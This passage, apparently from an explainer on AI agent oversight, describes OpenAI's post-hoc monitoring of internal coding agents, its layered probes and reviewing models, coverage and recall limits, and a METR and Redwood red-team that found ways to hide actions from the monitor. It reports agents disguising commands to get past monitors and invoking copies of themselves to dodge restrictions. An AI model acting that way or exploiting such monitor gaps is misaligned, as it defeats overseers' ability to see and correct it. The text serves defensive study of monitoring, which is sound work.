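Auto mode blocks an action before it runs, whereas OpenAI has reviewed its internal agents' work afterward. Earlier in 2026, the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, to review nearly all of its coding agents' sessions. This monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past monitors and calling copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, though OpenAI said it had not found sabotage or scheming.

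OpenAI has since added faster checks that run before the reasoning model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a response by people. According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, the probes check every token the monitored model produces and pass on suspicious signals. The full system therefore covers most of the range from pattern recognition to deliberate reasoning.

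Review after the fact comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a branch. It is better suited to misbehavior that develops over many steps, or to damage that people can still contain. A false alarm takes up reviewers' time but does not interrupt the agent's work, so the company can set a lower threshold for raising alarms as long as people can keep up with them. The reviewer can also see how the session ended, which is not yet known when a check runs before each action.

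Each company's treatment of the agent's reasoning suits a different kind of misbehavior. An overeager agent's explanation can persuade a monitor to accept a dangerous step, but a scheming agent's chain of thought may reveal a plan that isn't visible in its actions. Anthropic describes the approaches as complementary, because a check that reads only actions can still catch an agent that hides its reasoning.

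A reasoning monitor may also share the agent's blind spots if both are versions of the same model. OpenAI runs several monitors on each session, including older models, which should help if the monitors make different mistakes. People who review only what these monitors flag still cannot catch a problem that all the monitors miss.

Coverage limits recall too, since a monitor can't flag sessions it doesn't receive. OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that the evaluation organization METR later estimated that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used OpenAI's more capable models through another internal route, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty. If a monitor with 90% recall receives 85% of sessions,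 it catches about 77% of the bad ones, assuming these are spread evenly across all sessions.

They may be spread unevenly if an agent can influence what the monitor receives. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two testers from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for ways an agent could disable or evade the system as it stood in July. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the testers have not verified the fixes.
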